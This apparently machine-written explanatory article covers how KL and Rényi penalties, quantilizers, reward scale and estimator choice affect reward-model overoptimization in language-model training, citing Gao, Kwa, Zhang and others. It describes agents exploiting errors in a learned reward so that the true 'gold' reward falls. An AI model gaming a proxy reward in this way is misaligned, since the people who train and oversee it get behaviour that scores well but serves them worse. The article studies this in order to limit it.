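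As k grows without limit, the exponent falls to zero and the agent samples from all answers above the threshold in proportion to their default probabilities. This is a quantilizer, which Jessica Taylor proposed in 2016 as a safer alternative to maximising reward. A quantilizer ranks the default's actions by expected reward and draws at random from the top fraction f, so it makes no outcome more than 1/f times as likely as the default does. If f is one in a thousand, an accident that happens once in a million episodes under the default happens at most once in a thousand. An agent allowed the same KL divergence from the default, 6.9 nats, could cause the accident in up to 55% of episodes.

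The quantilizer's guarantee is useful only if harm is rare enough under the default. The quantilizer's benefits can also vanish when the reward has heavy-tailed errors. Kwa and colleagues prove that, if the errors are independent of the true utility and have much heavier tails than it does, the average true utility of outcomes above a reward threshold approaches the default's average as the threshold rises. A smaller f can therefore select more for error and less for true utility.

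Zhang and colleagues prove that a Rényi budget limits the gain in reward for a family of reward tails that includes some heavy tails, but not power laws such as the Pareto distribution. In the Pareto example, the reward has infinite variance, so the budget limits the gain only for Rényi orders above 2. Guarantees for KL penalties are also incomplete for heavy tails. *Online KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation under Misspecification* (2026) assumes light-tailed noise and leaves the heavy-tailed case to future work.

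To test their proposal, Zhang and colleagues trained a language model with 1.5 billion parameters using a small reward model and evaluated it with a stronger one. They made the tails of the training reward heavier by raising it to the power 6, 8 or 10 while keeping its sign. The score from the stronger reward model rose and then collapsed with a KL penalty, but usually rose and levelled off with Rényi penalties of orders 2 to 10. However, all the penalties had the same coefficient, and at these orders the Rényi divergence is at least as large as the KL divergence. Part of the difference may therefore come from a stronger penalty, which a larger KL coefficient might also have provided.

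### The scale of the reward

Multiplying every reward by ten has the same effect on the best policy as dividing the penalty coefficient α by ten, so α is hard to interpret without knowing the scale of the rewards. *GARDO* (2025), a method for training image generators, applies the formula for the best policy to errors in the reward. If two images are equally likely under the default but the learned reward rates the worse one 0.5 higher, then at α = 0.1 the best policy produces the worse image e⁵, or about 148, times as often as the better one. Multiplying the rewards by ten without changing α raises this factor to e⁵⁰.

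The scale of reward can change without anyone intending to weaken the KL penalty. A developer may retrain the reward model, or the training method may divide the rewards for each prompt by their standard deviation. If that standard deviation is 0.1, the division makes the penalty ten times weaker relative to the reward for that prompt. A KL budget does not depend on the scale of reward.

*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) points out that no choice of α can compensate when the reward is bad and the default policy is weak.

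### How far an agent can optimise a learned reward

Gao and colleagues measured when such exploitation begins. Because human judgements are expensive, they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judges. They trained proxy models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters on 100,000 pairs of answers that the larger model had labelled. They then optimised a language model against each proxy and tracked the larger model's score, the "gold" reward.

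The gold reward first rose and then usually fell as the language model moved away from the default. With d for the square root of the KL divergence, two formulas fitted the gain:

best of n samples: d · (a − b · d)

reinforcement learning: d · (a − b · log d)

The constants a and b depend on the proxy and the method. With best-of-n sampling, the gain peaks at d = a/(2b) and returns to zero at twice that distance, which is four times the divergence at the peak. Gao and colleagues chose this formula using data up to about 6 nats, and it then predicted results up to about 10 nats. Larger proxies and more training data gave higher gold rewards.

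Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning needed far more divergence than best-of-n sampling, both to improve the gold reward and to over-optimise. The same divergence can therefore correspond to very different amounts of optimisation. Adding a KL penalty made the gold reward level off sooner, much like stopping training early, but did not improve it at any given divergence. They warn that this result may depend on their training settings.

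If the proxy's errors were normally distributed and independent of quality, the gold reward would keep rising with the proxy reward, only more slowly. Kwa and colleagues suggest that the gold reward falls instead because the errors depend on quality, since answers with large errors may have features that people dislike. Having light-tailed errors is therefore not enough to prevent over-optimisation.

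*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning also fits methods that train directly on human preferences without a separate reward model. *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) found that a KL penalty greatly improved results with an ordinary reward model, but was unnecessary with one trained not to overrate unfamiliar answers.

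In September 2026, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, worked out how the useful KL budget depends on the amount of preference data. In their model, rewards are independent normal variables with standard deviation σ, and the designer has M comparisons between pairs of answers. The gain is at most

σ · √( 2 · min{ K, log(1 + 2pM) } )

where K is the KL budget in nats and p is the fraction of all possible answers that suit a given prompt. Once K exceeds the logarithm, a larger budget cannot raise this limit. With p = 1, that happens at 7.1 nats for 600 comparisons and at 13.3 nats for 300,000. Five hundred times as much data therefore raises the limit on the gain by only 37%.

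Aouad and colleagues tested the predicted dependence on data with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion. As M grew from 600 to 300,000, the square root of log M explained 95% to 99% of the variation in the highest gold reward. The plain logarithm fitted nearly as well, and slightly better for the smallest proxy with noisy labels. They selected or reweighted samples from the default policy in these tests, and left tests with actual policy training to future work.

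### When training applies a different penalty

A designer can choose the right default, divergence and coefficient and still train with the wrong penalty. Language-model training estimates the KL divergence from sampled tokens, and Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025), in *A Comedy of Estimators*, compare two common estimates:

−ln ρ and ρ − 1 − ln ρ

where ρ is again the reference's probability for the sampled token divided by the agent's. Both have the correct average, so either can report how far the agent has moved. But their effect on training depends on whether the program subtracts the estimate from the reward or adds it to the loss, the quantity that training lowers by following its gradient.

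| Estimate | Subtracted from the reward | Added to the loss |
|---|---|---|
| −ln ρ | The intended penalty; stable | No penalty on average; often unstable |
| ρ − 1 − ln ρ | Wrong gradient; training collapses | Reversed KL at each token; stable |

When −ln ρ is in the loss, its gradient is the gradient of the sampled token's log-probability. This averages to zero over the agent's own samples because the probabilities add up to 1. The term therefore adds noise but does not hold the agent near the reference.

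Subtracting ρ − 1 − ln ρ from the reward is worse. For a single decision, training then lowers KL(π ‖ π₀) − KL(π₀ ‖ π). Because KL(π₀ ‖ π) has no upper limit, the agent can keep lowering this difference by giving up actions that the reference policy takes. Shah and colleagues attribute the collapse to the estimate's large bias and variance.

They trained two models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, on mathematics problems and compared the two stable versions of the penalty at a coefficient of 0.05. The intended penalty gave better results than the widely used reversed one. The relative improvement was 6% on mathematics and 19% on science questions outside the training topic for the smaller model, and 16% and 4% for the larger one.

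Many large training runs save time by generating answers with a slightly outdated copy of the model. None of the four versions has the correct gradient in that case, but in tests with outdated copies, the two stable versions still prevented the instability that occurred without a penalty.
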